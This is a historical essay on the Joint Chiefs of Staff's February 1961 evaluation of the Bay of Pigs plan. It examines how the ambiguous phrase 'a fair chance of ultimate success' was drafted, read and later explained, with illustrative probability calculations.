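# The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" assessment before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion

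## The invasion plan and the request for a military opinion, March 1960 to January 1961

In the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, Cuban exiles whom the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained and armed tried to bring down Fidel Castro's government. About 1,400 men landed on 17 April, but the invasion collapsed within three days and Castro's forces captured nearly all of them. On 3 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services and their chairman) had given the Secretary of Defense their written opinion of an earlier version of the plan, which had a different landing site. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who led the officers behind the paper, later said that they had expected readers to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". He himself put the chance of success at about three in ten.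 Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) write in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case, that members of the new administration took the lack of criticism as an endorsement.

### From guerrilla teams to a landing force

Castro came to power in January 1959, when the Cuban strongman Fulgencio Batista fled the country. By early 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had come to regard Castro as an enemy, and during that year Castro signed trade agreements with the Soviet Union and expropriated $700 million of US-owned assets. CIA officers were already working to remove him. Their first idea, from a meeting on 18 January 1960, was for fewer than thirty exiles to join the underground in Cuba and set off a political upheaval. They were thinking of the 1954 coup in Guatemala, which the agency had engineered with 150 exiles.

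On 17 March 1960 Eisenhower approved a larger plan. The CIA would assemble a political opposition in exile, broadcast to Cuba by radio, build a secret network on the island and train a paramilitary force abroad, whose members would slip into Cuba in small groups to organise and lead resistance fighters. Eisenhower's condition, which he gave to the CIA's director, was that "our hand should not show in anything that is done", according to *The Bay of Pigs Invasion/Playa Girón*, a National Security Archive chronology drawn largely from declassified records. The first budget was $4.4 million. By the time of the landing it had reached $45 million, according to a later National Security Archive document collection (2026).

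The guerrilla plan had stalled by the autumn. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, later said that Cuba never had "a true organized underground" to receive men or supplies. From September, aircraft dropped arms into the Escambray mountains, where guerrillas were supposed to be operating, but the drops had little effect. Meanwhile, Soviet weapons strengthened Castro's army. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (2011), Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how the CIA radically changed the exiles' mission on 4 November. Sixty men continued training as guerrillas, while 38 US instructors began training the rest as airborne and amphibious assault troops.

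Bissell thought the change minor and did not consult Eisenhower about it at the time, but militarily it was a major one. A guerrilla team could fail without attracting much attention and another could try the next month, whereas a landing force would have to survive on one known piece of ground against whatever forces Castro could send. He had an army of about 32,000 and a militia that US officers put at 200,000.

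In December the CIA proposed a landing by 600 to 750 men, after air strikes had destroyed Castro's aircraft. The planners settled on Trinidad, a town on the south coast near the Escambray. They expected the exiles to hold a beachhead, disaffected Cubans to join them, and a general uprising to follow. On 3 January 1961, the day he broke off diplomatic relations with Cuba, Eisenhower agreed that the force should grow as much as possible. By early February it had 1,004 men, 826 of them in the ground unit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the text of the 3 February evaluation. The men called themselves Brigade 2506. Eisenhower left office without having seen or approved the Trinidad plan.

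John F. Kennedy, who succeeded Eisenhower on 20 January, inherited the exile force and kept the condition that the American role stay secret. The day before, he had asked Eisenhower whether the United States should back the operation even if its part became public, and Eisenhower had said yes. Kennedy was much less willing. He wanted Castro gone, but the State Department warned him that an open attack without the backing of the Organization of American States would do grave political damage across Latin America. He was also wary of war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that on 25 January he described Americans as bellicose towards Russia and Cuba yet strongly against going to war, and doubted that they could have it both ways. Two weeks later he asked whether the exiles could land gradually and take shape as a Cuban force, "not as an invasion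 force sent by the Yankees".

The United States could probably no longer deny its role convincingly. The *New York Times* had described the training base in Guatemala on its front page on 10 January, and after the defeat the CIA's own inspector general called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". But Kennedy's advisers still planned as if the US role could stay hidden. This ruled out US troops, the only means that military planners were sure would work.

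### Who owned the plan

The plan belonged to the CIA. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, had kept his post under the new president. Bissell, his deputy director for plans, ran the project and argued for it at the White House. Most of the people who had to judge it were new to their jobs. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, was reserved and had come from the presidency of the Rockefeller Foundation. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was 44 and had just become president of the Ford Motor Company when Kennedy chose him. His military experience was in wartime logistics. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was dismantling Eisenhower's system of boards and committees.

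General Lyman Lemnitzer of the Army had chaired the Joint Chiefs since October 1960. Admiral Arleigh Burke was in his sixth year as head of the Navy. General David Shoup, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, had won the Medal of Honor in the assault on Tarawa in 1943, so he knew first-hand what a contested landing involved. The other two Chiefs were General Thomas White of the Air Force and General George Decker of the Army. The officers of the Joint Staff worked under the Chiefs and drafted their papers. One of them, Gray, headed a small division that dealt with "subsidiary activities" and represented the Chiefs on a working group with the CIA and the State Department.

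Gray first heard the plan in full on 11 January 1961, almost ten months after Eisenhower had approved the original programme. His group then compared three ways of removing Castro by force if the CIA's operation proved inadequate: an attack by US forces alone, an invasion by a volunteer army that the United States openly trained and supported, and a combination of the two. The group concluded that only the options using US forces would assure success. Lemnitzer informally approved this conclusion before Gray presented it to the working group on 19 January.

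The Chiefs did not have the same freedom with the CIA's own plan. Burke said in 1975 that they had wanted to put it through their normal staff work, but the administration had not let them. Officials told them many times that it was not their plan and asked only for their personal opinions on parts of it. Bates and Rosenbloom add that the Chiefs were still following Eisenhower's rules, under which they briefed but did not advise, so volunteering a view on a CIA operation would have seemed impertinent.

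Burke's account should be read with some caution, because he was defending the Chiefs after a failure for which many people had blamed them, and it suited him to remember their role as narrow. The Chiefs also had some knowledge of the project. At Eisenhower's meeting of 3 January, Lemnitzer had agreed with a description of the exiles as the best army in Latin America. But the dates support Burke on the main point, because the CIA had chosen the force, the method and the landing site before any Joint Staff officer had a chance to study them.

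### The last week of January 1961

On 22 January, two days after the inauguration, Rusk, McNamara and other senior appointees heard about the Cuban project at the State Department. (Bates and Rosenbloom say Kennedy attended, but the National Security Archive lists only his officials.) Gray told the group that removing Castro would require open US backing. In *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA's account, Barnes noted that the meeting was long and detailed and reached no definite conclusions. The CIA left with a list of tasks, two of which concerned the open US involvement Kennedy hoped to avoid. It was to plan with the Pentagon for military support in case the operation needed it, and to estimate how the rest of the world would react to overt US action.

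Kennedy met the Chiefs on 25 January to discuss Cuba among many other items, including Laos, the Congo, prisoners of war and the outflow of gold. Lemnitzer told him that time was working against the United States, as Castro was tightening police control and had received at least 30,000 tons of military equipment from Czechoslovakia. He said the clandestine forces were therefore no longer strong enough and the plans needed "a basic expansion". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes the existing plans as ending with US forces coming to support the guerrillas. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the military was ready to do this.

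Two days later, on 27 January, the Chiefs put their doubts in writing to McNamara. They said that the aim should be Castro's speedy overthrow and that the CIA's plan "does not assure the accomplishment of the objective". They added that nobody had worked out in detail how to exploit a success or what direct action to take if the plan fell short, and they wanted an interdepartmental group to draw up an overall plan. Part of their argument came from a paper White had given his colleagues on 10 January, which saw little hope of a successful popular uprising and concluded that decisive interference had to come from outside Cuba. This was a serious objection because the CIA's landing of a thousand men was meant to start an uprising.

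The CIA's own analysts had similar doubts. Also on 27 January, Sherman Kent, who chaired the agency's Board of National Estimates, advised Dulles that Castro would probably lose popularity but still grow stronger, because his security forces were improving faster than his support was falling. Kent's board did not know about the invasion, so the analysts best placed to judge the odds of an uprising could not assess the plan that relied on one.

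The working group met that same morning with Gray present. Willauer reported in *Memorandum from Ambassador Willauer to Rusk, January 27* that the group had prepared a list of decisions for the President to take the next day. On 28 January Kennedy gathered his senior advisers in the Cabinet Room for his first full briefing on Cuba as President. Dulles said that Castro's military power was growing rapidly and that popular opposition to him was increasing greatly. McNamara and Lemnitzer said that no action the government had so far authorised would remove Castro. The State Department repeated its warning about overt force.

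Kennedy then ordered the CIA to continue and step up its propaganda, political action and sabotage. He asked the State Department to prepare a proposal for isolating Castro with the help of other Latin American governments. He also ordered the Defense Department and the CIA to review proposals for landing the exile force in Cuba and report the results to him promptly. This third order was the request for a military opinion that led to the evaluation of 3 February.

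The discussion continued at the Pentagon at 2.30 that afternoon. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, McNamara questioned whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile. Burke thought that the Cubans could get onto the beach, but that "it was a matter of how long they could stay there". McNamara wanted the CIA to be told that its plan was not a good one and that it needed another, and Lemnitzer agreed. This account comes from a review that Naval Intelligence prepared on 5 May, after the defeat, when the Navy had little reason to play down early scepticism. But it fits the memorandum of 27 January, which the Chiefs wrote before they knew the outcome.

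### What an estimate of success has to fix

Kennedy's order, as Bundy recorded it, did not define success, so whoever answered it had to define it or leave that to the reader.

If a builder tells a family there is a good chance their kitchen will be ready, they still do not know whether "ready" means that the stove works or that the last tile is on the wall (the event), whether he is assuming that the cupboards arrive on schedule (the conditions), whether he means by Friday or by summer (the time), or how likely a "good chance" is (the probability). An estimate that leaves any of these open can mean different things to two careful listeners.

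In January 1961 the Joint Chiefs and the CIA planners meant different things by success. For the Chiefs, on 27 January, it meant overthrowing Castro. The CIA planners had written on 4 January that the invasion force would seize and defend a small area, and would not try to break out early unless Cubans rose in revolt or US forces intervened. On 30 January they told senior colleagues that the likelihood of success was very high, by which they meant holding the area long enough to bring in a provisional government and to provide a rationale for using US forces openly. A person could therefore accept both their estimate and the Chiefs' verdict of three days before.

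The planners considered it crucial to knock out Castro's aircraft and warships before the landing ships made their final run to the beach, and they expected a revolt to follow. In December 1959 a senior CIA official had proposed overthrowing Castro within a year, but the Chiefs now asked only for speed. An estimate without a deadline is hard to prove wrong, because a revolt five years later could still count as success.

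A verbal probability states a chance in words, as when a doctor says that an operation will "probably" relieve knee pain. A numerical probability states it as a percentage, a range of percentages or odds. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance of rain, which is the same as odds of 30 to 70.

A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else happens first. A traveller may have a 90% chance of catching her connection if her first train is on time. If that train is on time only half the time, and she always misses the connection when it is late, her real chance is 45%. For the landing the same sum would run:

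P(success) = P(uprising) × P(success if there is an uprising) + P(no uprising) × P(success if there is none)

To use invented figures, if an uprising had a 40% chance of happening, and the invasion had a 75% chance of success with an uprising and none without one, the overall chance of success would be 30%. An officer could honestly report either the 75% or the 30%, but a reader who forgot that the 75% depended on an uprising would be badly misled.

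Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so the defeat at the Bay of Pigs cannot by itself show that an estimate of 30% was right or that one of 60% was wrong.

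## What the evaluation of 3 February 1961 said and how it was written

Work on Kennedy's question began at once. According to the State Department's note on the Pentagon meeting, McNamara learned on the afternoon of 28 January that the Joint Staff already had instructions to appraise the CIA's plan. On 3 February, the Chiefs sent him JCSM-57-61, "Military Evaluation of the CIA Para-Military Plan, Cuba".

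### From the briefing to the signature

The officers learned the plan from its advocates. On 30 January Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine who led the CIA's military planning for the landing, rehearsed the briefing with his staff in front of senior CIA officials. Drain's *Memorandum for the record, January 30* describes a ninety-minute presentation, after which the officials criticised the plan at some length and suggested changes. The planners stressed that the landing would need no open US military support apart from one Navy ship to carry landing craft, and that the exiles would not need to be evacuated if they lost their first position, because they could disperse and survive. Both claims influenced the Chiefs' paper.

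Gray heard the briefing on 31 January with his officers, who came from the Joint Staff's intelligence, operations, logistics and planning directorates and from the individual services. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff dates the group's formal creation to the next day. According to that history, only Gray, the Chiefs, their deputies and a few directors knew the whole plan, so some of the officers who did the analysis probably knew only part of it.

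The group concluded that the Brigade could hold its ground for four days, given complete surprise and total control of the air. Gray took this to Lieutenant General Earle Wheeler, the Director of the Joint Staff, who wanted a judgement on the prospects of the whole operation. Wheeler suggested "fair" and Gray agreed. Gray also put the odds at three in ten, but they did not go into the paper. The official history takes this exchange from a book Peter Wyden published eighteen years later, in 1979, so the details may not be exact. If the account is right, Wheeler's "fair" left out the event, length of time and conditions that the group had specified in its estimate.

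On 1 February Wheeler told Lemnitzer that the overall plan was "basically sound". Two days later the Chiefs' paper used that phrase only for the scheme of manoeuvre for securing the beachhead. Gray briefed the Chiefs for 20 minutes on 3 February on the paper, which had seventeen conclusions. After they approved it, McNamara added a handwritten note allowing them to send it to the CIA and discuss it there.

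### What the officers could check for themselves

None of the drafters had seen the Brigade. The Chiefs wrote that their view of its "combat worth" was based on "second and third hand reports", so they asked for a team of officers to inspect it. The drafters wrote in Annex B, which holds the reasoning behind the conclusions, that they had obtained all their information about the exile force at the briefing of 31 January and had found no sign that anyone had tested its readiness for combat against a standard checklist.

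Even the size of the force was uncertain. The drafters gave it as 1,004 in one annex and about 1,040 in the other. The parts they listed (826 on the ground, about 100 in the air arm and about 40 at sea) add up to about 966. The discrepancies are small, but they suggest that nobody had time to reconcile the figures.

The Chiefs could draw on the Joint Staff's own study of the terrain and distances, but they depended on the CIA in judging the quality of the force. Hawkins's record for the CIA describes a four-month search of the Cuban coast that ended at Trinidad, and Joint Staff officers independently chose the same place. The area had usable beaches, a drop zone close to the hill that commanded the town, and few roads, which the invaders could cut by destroying bridges. The officers also calculated how quickly Castro's troops could arrive.

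### The seventeen conclusions

The memorandum to McNamara set out its conclusions in paragraphs lettered a to q. A study that repeated them followed, along with an annex of facts, the annex of discussion and five appendices. The State Department later published all of this except the appendices and the repeated text.

In paragraph a, before any military detail, the Chiefs wrote that success was "dependent on the degree of local Cuban support". They wanted the government to keep assessing that support until it decided whether to go ahead. They then endorsed Trinidad as the best site in Cuba and discussed the journey there.

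The Chiefs worried about getting the force to Cuba. Aircraft would carry the troops to Puerto Cabezas in Nicaragua over three nights, and Castro's sympathisers might notice the traffic at a site where there had been recent construction. Ships would load at New Orleans, in Guatemala, in Nicaragua and at Vieques in Puerto Rico, then sail separately to a meeting point off the Cayman Islands, with no crew knowing the other ships' orders. The Chiefs asked for the flights to be re-examined and for the loading to be centrally controlled.

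Paragraphs e, f and g deal with the attack itself. In each of them the Chiefs wrote that a part of it "should be successful":

- **The air strikes** should succeed if they achieved surprise and if the CIA had estimated Castro's air defences correctly. In Annex B the officers added that the strikes could fail if Cuba had jets and trained pilots, or ground-to-air missiles. If surprise was lost, Castro might get a few aircraft into the air, and smoke from burning sugar cane could hide some of the targets.
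- **The parachute drop** should succeed because opposition to it was "highly improbable".
- **The landing from the sea** should succeed even against light opposition. The personnel and plans for supplying it, however, were "marginal at best", and against moderate, determined resistance supply would be inadequate.

The conclusions said that the landing should work but did not mention the troops' lack of amphibious training, so a reader who stopped at paragraph q would not have learned of it. According to Annex B, the men who were to land from the sea had received no such training, and none was scheduled before the operation. The drafters thought this would not be too serious if the landing was unopposed, and recommended at least practice on mock-ups.

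The whole sequence was also less likely to succeed than any one part, even if each part "should be successful." If, for illustration, the strikes, the drop and the landing each had an independent 90% chance, all three would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice they were linked. Aircraft that survived the strikes could attack the ships, so a failure at the start would make later failures more likely. The Chiefs gave no combined estimate for the three.

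Once ashore, the invaders were to seize four strong points around the beachhead. The Chiefs thought this plan sound but wanted more planning for the use of local people and facilities. The CIA meant to bring nearby anti-Castro guerrillas into the beachhead, but the Chiefs preferred that they keep fighting outside it and hold a base to which the Brigade could retreat.

The Chiefs estimated that, without interference, the Cuban Army could move substantial forces to Trinidad by D+2, two days after the landing, and would need at least two more days to prepare a coordinated attack. Small probing attacks could begin earlier. The Chiefs expected the Brigade to withstand the initial attacks because Castro's army had no experience of coordinated offensives. But without "a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces", they wrote, the army could eventually reduce the beachhead, even if local volunteers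 joined the invaders. They said they could not estimate how long this would take.

Paragraph n, the most useful to a president who wanted to keep the American role hidden, stated that the operation "would not necessarily require overt U.S. intervention". When the Joint Staff first heard the plan in outline, its officers had understood that the exiles would occupy a small perimeter in the mountains, where Castro could surround and destroy them. If Washington had by then recognised a provisional government, it would have had to rescue them for the sake of its own prestige. The officers changed their minds when they heard in the detailed briefing that a defeated Brigade would withdraw and join the guerrillas. But they still warned that if the United States recognised the new government and the beachhead then fell, the President would face the question of open support, and they wanted him to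 consider this when he made the basic decision.

The summary begins in paragraph p, where the Chiefs gave "a favorable assessment", subject to their earlier reservations, of the likelihood of "initial military success". Ultimate success would depend on "political factors", which they defined as a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. In paragraph q, the last, they considered that despite the plan's shortcomings, its "timely execution" had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Even if it did not immediately achieve everything desired, they thought it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow.

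### Favourable, unfavourable and unknown

Near its end, Annex B lists seven favourable factors, three unfavourable ones and two unknowns as the basis for its judgement of the Brigade's ability to accomplish its mission. The right-hand column of the table gives details about each factor from elsewhere in the paper.

| Factor in the drafters' list | Details elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|
| **Favourable:** probably unopposed landing | About 1,200 militia in the beachhead area, with probably divided loyalties |
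| **Favourable:** probable lack of air opposition | Depends on surprise and on the CIA's estimate of Cuban air defences |
| **Favourable:** friendly air support | 32 aircraft, but 18 trained pilots |
| **Favourable:** terrain suited to fixed defence | A perimeter of about 11 miles for a ground force of 826 |
| **Favourable:** remoteness | Nearest army force about 100 miles away, with some 6,000 troops |
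| **Favourable:** help from guerrillas | An estimated 660 men within 25 miles, who "may cooperate" |
| **Favourable:** high motivation and morale | No first-hand assessment of the men |
| **Unfavourable:** no reserves | All four rifle companies have ground to hold |
| **Unfavourable:** no logistic support elements | 18 men with logistic duties, all in the headquarters |
| **Unfavourable:** no freedom of manoeuvre | Four strong points on the perimeter |
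| **Unknown:** popular support | "Considerable local support" is probable |
| **Unknown:** the Cuban Army's ability to counterattack successfully | The army has no experience of coordinated attacks |

Several of the seven favorable factors were assumptions, which made the balance of seven to three less encouraging than it looks. The two unknowns were also central to the Chiefs' predictions. In paragraph l the Chiefs relied on the Cuban Army's inexperience to predict that the Brigade would survive the first attacks, yet their officers listed the army's ability to counterattack as unknown. In paragraph p they made ultimate success depend on an uprising or further troops, but popular support was the other unknown.

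The evaluation was more confident about popular support in some places than in others. Its annex of facts said that volunteers would "undoubtedly" come forward, though in numbers nobody could estimate, and that the first ships would carry arms for 1,500 of them. The discussion said that all sections of the population, including soldiers and militia, would probably support the invasion if its leaders got their message out rapidly and with a united voice. It added that a split among the leaders, or the lack of an appealing programme, could prevent any effective support, and that heavy bombing might turn people towards Castro. The list of factors described the degree of support as unknown.

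On 24 January the planning directorate, to which Gray belonged, had been much gloomier. In a draft discussion of that date, quoted in the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, its officers thought the plan's possible success "very doubtful", citing the lack of predictable mass discontent and Castro's rapid military build-up. On 3 February the Chiefs gave the plan a fair chance of success. The detailed briefing partly explains the change, since the officers now knew that the force could retreat into the mountains. But this did not make an uprising more likely, and the evaluation has no new evidence from inside Cuba to explain the improved outlook for popular support.

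### Two events under one phrase

The paper uses "fair chance" about two different events, once in paragraph q and once in paragraph 12d of Annex B, right after the list of factors.

The drafters had set out the Brigade's mission in three parts. It was to:

- **(2a)** invade Cuba by sea and air;
- **(2b)** hold a beachhead long enough to establish a provisional government, attract volunteers and set off uprisings throughout the island;
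- **(2c)** join the existing guerrillas and fight on with them if driven from the beachhead.

In paragraph 12d they judged that the Brigade "should be able" to accomplish 2a and 2c. Because 2b depended on popular support and on the political and psychological side of the plan, they wrote that its success could not "be definitely assured" but that it had "a fair chance of success".

The officers were fairly confident that the exiles could land, and that they could escape to the hills if they lost the beachhead. They were less confident about everything between landing and retreat, which was the purpose of the operation.

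Paragraph q applies the same words to the plan as a whole and to "ultimate success", a term the Chiefs did not define. Their memorandum opens by describing the CIA's plan as one for "the overthrow of the Castro regime", so ultimate success most naturally means Castro's fall. But overthrowing him was not one of the Brigade's three tasks. The Brigade could complete 2b by setting up a provisional government on a few square miles of coast, with revolts starting elsewhere, and still leave Castro in Havana with an army.

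If Castro's overthrow depended on the beachhead and the uprisings, it could not have been more likely than the outcome in 2b, and it was almost certainly less likely, because something further had to go right. If "fair" accurately described the chances of 2b, it probably overstated the chances of an overthrow. The other route was for a defeated Brigade to carry on in the mountains and wear the regime down. The evaluation gave some weight to this possibility, stating that a Brigade which withdrew would "not have completely failed in its mission".

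Neither passage shows which was written first. Wheeler may have borrowed "fair" from the officers' judgement of 2b, or he may have suggested the word to them for the annex. A reader could work out the difference only from the enclosed study, because the Chiefs did not list the three tasks in the memorandum.

The end of paragraph q made the predicted event even vaguer. It said that a plan that fell short of "the full results desired" could still contribute to Castro's eventual fall. That wording would cover a failed landing that encouraged a later conspiracy, or a guerrilla war that lasted for years. It is hard to think of an outcome that would have proved the clause wrong.

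### Whether the estimate assumed an uprising

A different uncertainty is whether the Chiefs' estimate was conditional on an uprising or already allowed for the chance that none would come.

According to the State Department's summary of the published documents, the Chiefs concluded that the plan had a fair chance "if significant local support for the assault forces developed within the first 2 days". This condition does not appear in paragraph q, the other published conclusions or the annexes. The compiler most likely combined the dependence on local support in paragraph a with the arrival of substantial Cuban forces by D+2 in paragraph k. Annex B also gives a two-day figure for the movement of Castro's troops. Although the Chiefs did not write it, the combined condition makes some military sense, because local support would be worth most before the army arrived.

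The wording favours the unconditional reading. "Timely execution" is the only condition in the estimate itself. Annex B also gives the dependence on popular support as the reason success was uncertain, which would make little sense if the estimate already assumed that support. But the statement that ultimate success would depend on an uprising or follow-on forces is in paragraph p, immediately before paragraph q, and a reader could easily have applied that condition to q as well.

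The Chiefs did not say who would supply the follow-on forces. The CIA's January concept, quoted in a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reprints, had named open US intervention as the alternative to an uprising. Annex B mentions troops from other Latin American countries as another possibility but adds that the plan made no allowance for them. With US forces excluded and no Latin American forces arranged, only the uprising remained. As reprinted, the chronology's entry for 3 February quotes the statement that ultimate success "will depend upon political factors" but leaves out the Chiefs' definition of those factors, which makes the condition look much vaguer than it was.

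A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the uprising mattered. Suppose that the Brigade had an 80% chance of holding the beachhead, and that if it did so there was a 35% chance of an uprising large enough to bring Castro down. Ignoring other routes to success, the overall chance would be:

0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28, or 28%

Now suppose that the military estimate stays the same but the chance of such an uprising is 75%:

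0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%

The first plan would probably fail and the second would probably work, even though the Brigade is equally good in both. Better soldiers would not have made the first plan likely to succeed, because raising the chance of holding the beachhead from 80% to 95%, while leaving the chance of an uprising at 35%, increases the overall chance of success only to about 33%.

The drafters had listed the degree of popular support as unknown, so they had no firm basis for choosing between 35% and 75%, and "a fair chance" could cover both. If the chance of holding the beachhead was 80%, a reader who took "fair" to mean 50% was in effect assuming a 62.5% chance of a successful uprising, while one who took it to mean 30% was assuming 37.5%. If the Chiefs had stated the military and political estimates separately, readers could have seen that the first came from the Joint Staff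 and that the second needed an opinion from people who studied Cuba.

Even this version is too simple. An uprising might begin and then fail, as many do. If only 70% of the uprisings in the example brought Castro down, the 28% figure would fall to about 20% and the 60% figure to 42%. Follow-on forces would raise both figures by adding another way to succeed.

### By when, and how likely

The Chiefs set no date for "ultimate success". "Ultimate" and "eventual" both place it some way off, and "immediately" suggests only that the full result might come slowly. The chronology's quotation of paragraph q, in the A-Mark Foundation's reprint, omits even "immediately". An official who expected Castro to fall within weeks and one who expected a guerrilla campaign lasting until 1963 could both have accepted the sentence, although they would have needed very different plans for supplying the exiles.

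In paragraph o, the Chiefs wrote that the government had to decide whether to start by D-21, twenty-one days before the landing. Hawkins's record for the CIA gives 4 March as the date originally chosen for Trinidad, which would have put the deadline on 11 February, eight days after the paper reached McNamara.

The planners wanted to land before Cuban pilots in Czechoslovakia finished their jet training, which could happen by April, and before Castro destroyed the guerrillas near Trinidad. The estimate was therefore likely to go out of date as the weeks passed, even if the plan stayed the same. The Chiefs alluded to this problem with the word "timely", but they did not say when a landing would be too late or how far the chance of success would then fall.

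The last uncertainty is how high a probability "fair" meant. The word can mean mediocre, as on a school report, where it ranks below "good", or considerable, as in "a fair amount". The drafters gave no scale to show which sense they intended, and the surrounding words suggest the lower one in Annex B and the higher one in paragraph q. Annex B says the Brigade "should be able" to land and to withdraw, but gives it only a fair chance for the part that could not "be definitely assured". The sentence in paragraph q begins with "Despite the shortcomings" and ends with the benefits of a partial result, so "fair" sounds like encouragement. McNamara would have read the encouraging version first and the more cautious one only on the last page of the discussion.

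"Cannot be definitely assured" gives little idea of the odds, because it would be true of a plan with a 95% chance of success or a 5% chance. "Favorable", in paragraph p, has no number either, and it applies only to initial military success. Hawkins nevertheless wrote in his record for the CIA that the evaluation had produced "a favorable assessment of this plan", which applied the Chiefs' stronger word for the landing to the whole operation.

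Staff of the Assassination Records Review Board gave the paper a more careful reading in a 1997 note, reproduced by The Black Vault, an online collection of declassified files. They described the paper as "guarded approval" of the plan's individual aspects, with many carefully worded caveats. This describes paragraphs b to o well, but the staff also called the sentence in paragraph q "the key words" of the document, and that sentence has fewer caveats than almost any other part of the evaluation.

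## What the authors and the Chiefs said they had meant

The Chiefs' paper of 3 February gave no percentage or odds for the invasion or any part of it. The figure of three in ten comes from an interview Gray gave Peter Wyden about fifteen years later for Wyden's book *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story* (1979). Several others responsible for the paper testified to an official inquiry in May 1961, within five weeks of the defeat, and their answers fit Gray's figure only loosely.

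### Gray's interview with Wyden

In *War and Chance*, a book about how foreign policy officials deal with uncertainty, Friedman (2019) quotes Wyden's description of Gray as "still severely troubled" that he had not insisted on figures. Gray considered the misreading of "fair" one of the project's key misunderstandings. He and his officers had expected people to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", so he saw the sentence as a warning.

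Friedman compares this sense of "fair" to a grade of C on a test. The comparison works for faint praise, but it does not fit Gray's figure of three chances in ten, because a C is a passing grade and a plan with those odds would fail more than twice as often as it succeeded.

It is not clear how Gray arrived at three in ten. His officers had a stated basis for their narrower estimate of four days on the beachhead, but Friedman reports none for the overall odds, and the annexes to the evaluation contain no calculation that produces them. The number was probably Gray's general impression of the plan, formed when Wheeler wanted to know how the whole operation was likely to turn out.

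The two accounts that rely on Wyden also differ about whose estimate it was. In the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Gray himself put the odds at three in ten. In Friedman's version, Gray told Wyden that the Joint Chiefs believed the odds were roughly that. The difference matters because Gray knew his own opinion firsthand but could only report what he had heard or inferred about theirs. He may have given the Chiefs a number aloud when he briefed them on 3 February, but Lemnitzer did not mention one when the inquiry asked him about the plan's chances.

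There is no good evidence that Wheeler agreed to the number either. On 1 February he told Lemnitzer that the plan was "basically sound", which would be a strange way to describe a plan he thought had a 70 percent chance of failing.

Gray's regret at not having "insisted" suggests that he met resistance to including the figure in the paper, or at least expected it. But the verb is Wyden's, and Gray may simply not have pressed the point. Another explanation is that the drafters did not write any of their forecasts as numbers. They counted men, aircraft, miles and hours, but made predictions in phrases such as "should be successful", so a single percentage in the last paragraph would have looked out of place. It would also have been awkward, because if the Chiefs had given "a favorable assessment" of the landing and then a 30% chance for the whole operation, McNamara would probably have asked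 what they expected to go wrong after the landing.

### Three in ten and three to one

Later writers disagree about the figure. Friedman gives roughly three in ten. Retellings that follow *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, give 25%, or odds of "3 to 1 against". Odds of three to one against mean one success for every three failures:

1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, or 25%

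Three in ten means three successes for every seven failures:

3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30, or 30%

A three in ten chance is 7 to 3 against, or about 2.3 to 1. Rounding that gives 2 to 1 against, which is 33%, so rounding does not explain the lower figure. Most likely somebody remembered the "three" and turned "three in ten" into "three to one". Friedman and the official history both took the number from Wyden and both give three in ten, so 30% is better supported.

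The difference of five percentage points matters little in practice, since a president would be unlikely to approve a plan at 30% and refuse it at 25%. A bigger problem is that both figures make a remembered impression look like a measurement. Someone who reads "30%" in a book about forecasting could easily assume that the figure was in the Chiefs' files.

### The setting of the 1961 testimony

On 22 April 1961, three days after the Brigade's defeat, Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor, a retired Army officer, to find out what had gone wrong. Allen Dulles of the CIA, Admiral Burke, and Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, joined him. Dulles and Burke therefore questioned witnesses about an operation in which they had taken part. The note-takers recorded the general substance of the answers rather than the exact words, so single phrases in the record may not be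 reliable.

Pfeiffer, a CIA employee, wrote in his history *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs* (1984) that every witness had interests to protect. He added that officers who had worked on the project risked their careers if they suggested that White House changes had hurt the invasion, because Robert Kennedy shouted down or dismissed such remarks. Pfeiffer was not neutral either. He thought that the CIA had taken all the blame for the failure while the President and his circle escaped it.

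The safest position for a Chief was probably that the original plan had been workable but not certain to succeed, and most of the testimony comes close to this. A Chief who claimed to have foreseen the failure would have had to explain why he let the invasion go ahead. If he claimed to have expected success, he could blame later changes to the plan. The landing moved to the Bay of Pigs (the Zapata plan) after February, and on the eve of the invasion Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for dawn.

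### Shoup and McNamara

On 8 May, the group asked General Shoup of the Marine Corps how he had interpreted the phrase "fair chance". He answered that "the plan they had should have accomplished the mission" (quoted by Friedman).

Shoup's words are hard to reconcile with odds of three in ten. He may have used "the mission" to mean the Brigade's tasks on the beachhead, which would have been easier to accomplish than Castro's overthrow. He may also have used "the plan they had" to mean the plan with all its air strikes, so that his estimate depended on those strikes being carried out. Even so, an officer who had expected the plan to fail seven times in ten would hardly have said that it should have worked.

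A later story makes Shoup more pessimistic. In *David Shoup*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, he advises against the invasion and lays a map of Cuba over a map of the United States to show how long the island is. He then adds a small red dot to show the size of Tarawa, and says that capturing it took three days and 18,000 Marines. The story is compatible with his testimony if Shoup was using the maps to argue about how many troops it would take to conquer Cuba, since the Brigade was never supposed to conquer it alone. If the two conflict, the testimony deserves more weight, because Shoup gave it three weeks after the defeat, while the story seems to come from a later account by the journalist David Halberstam.

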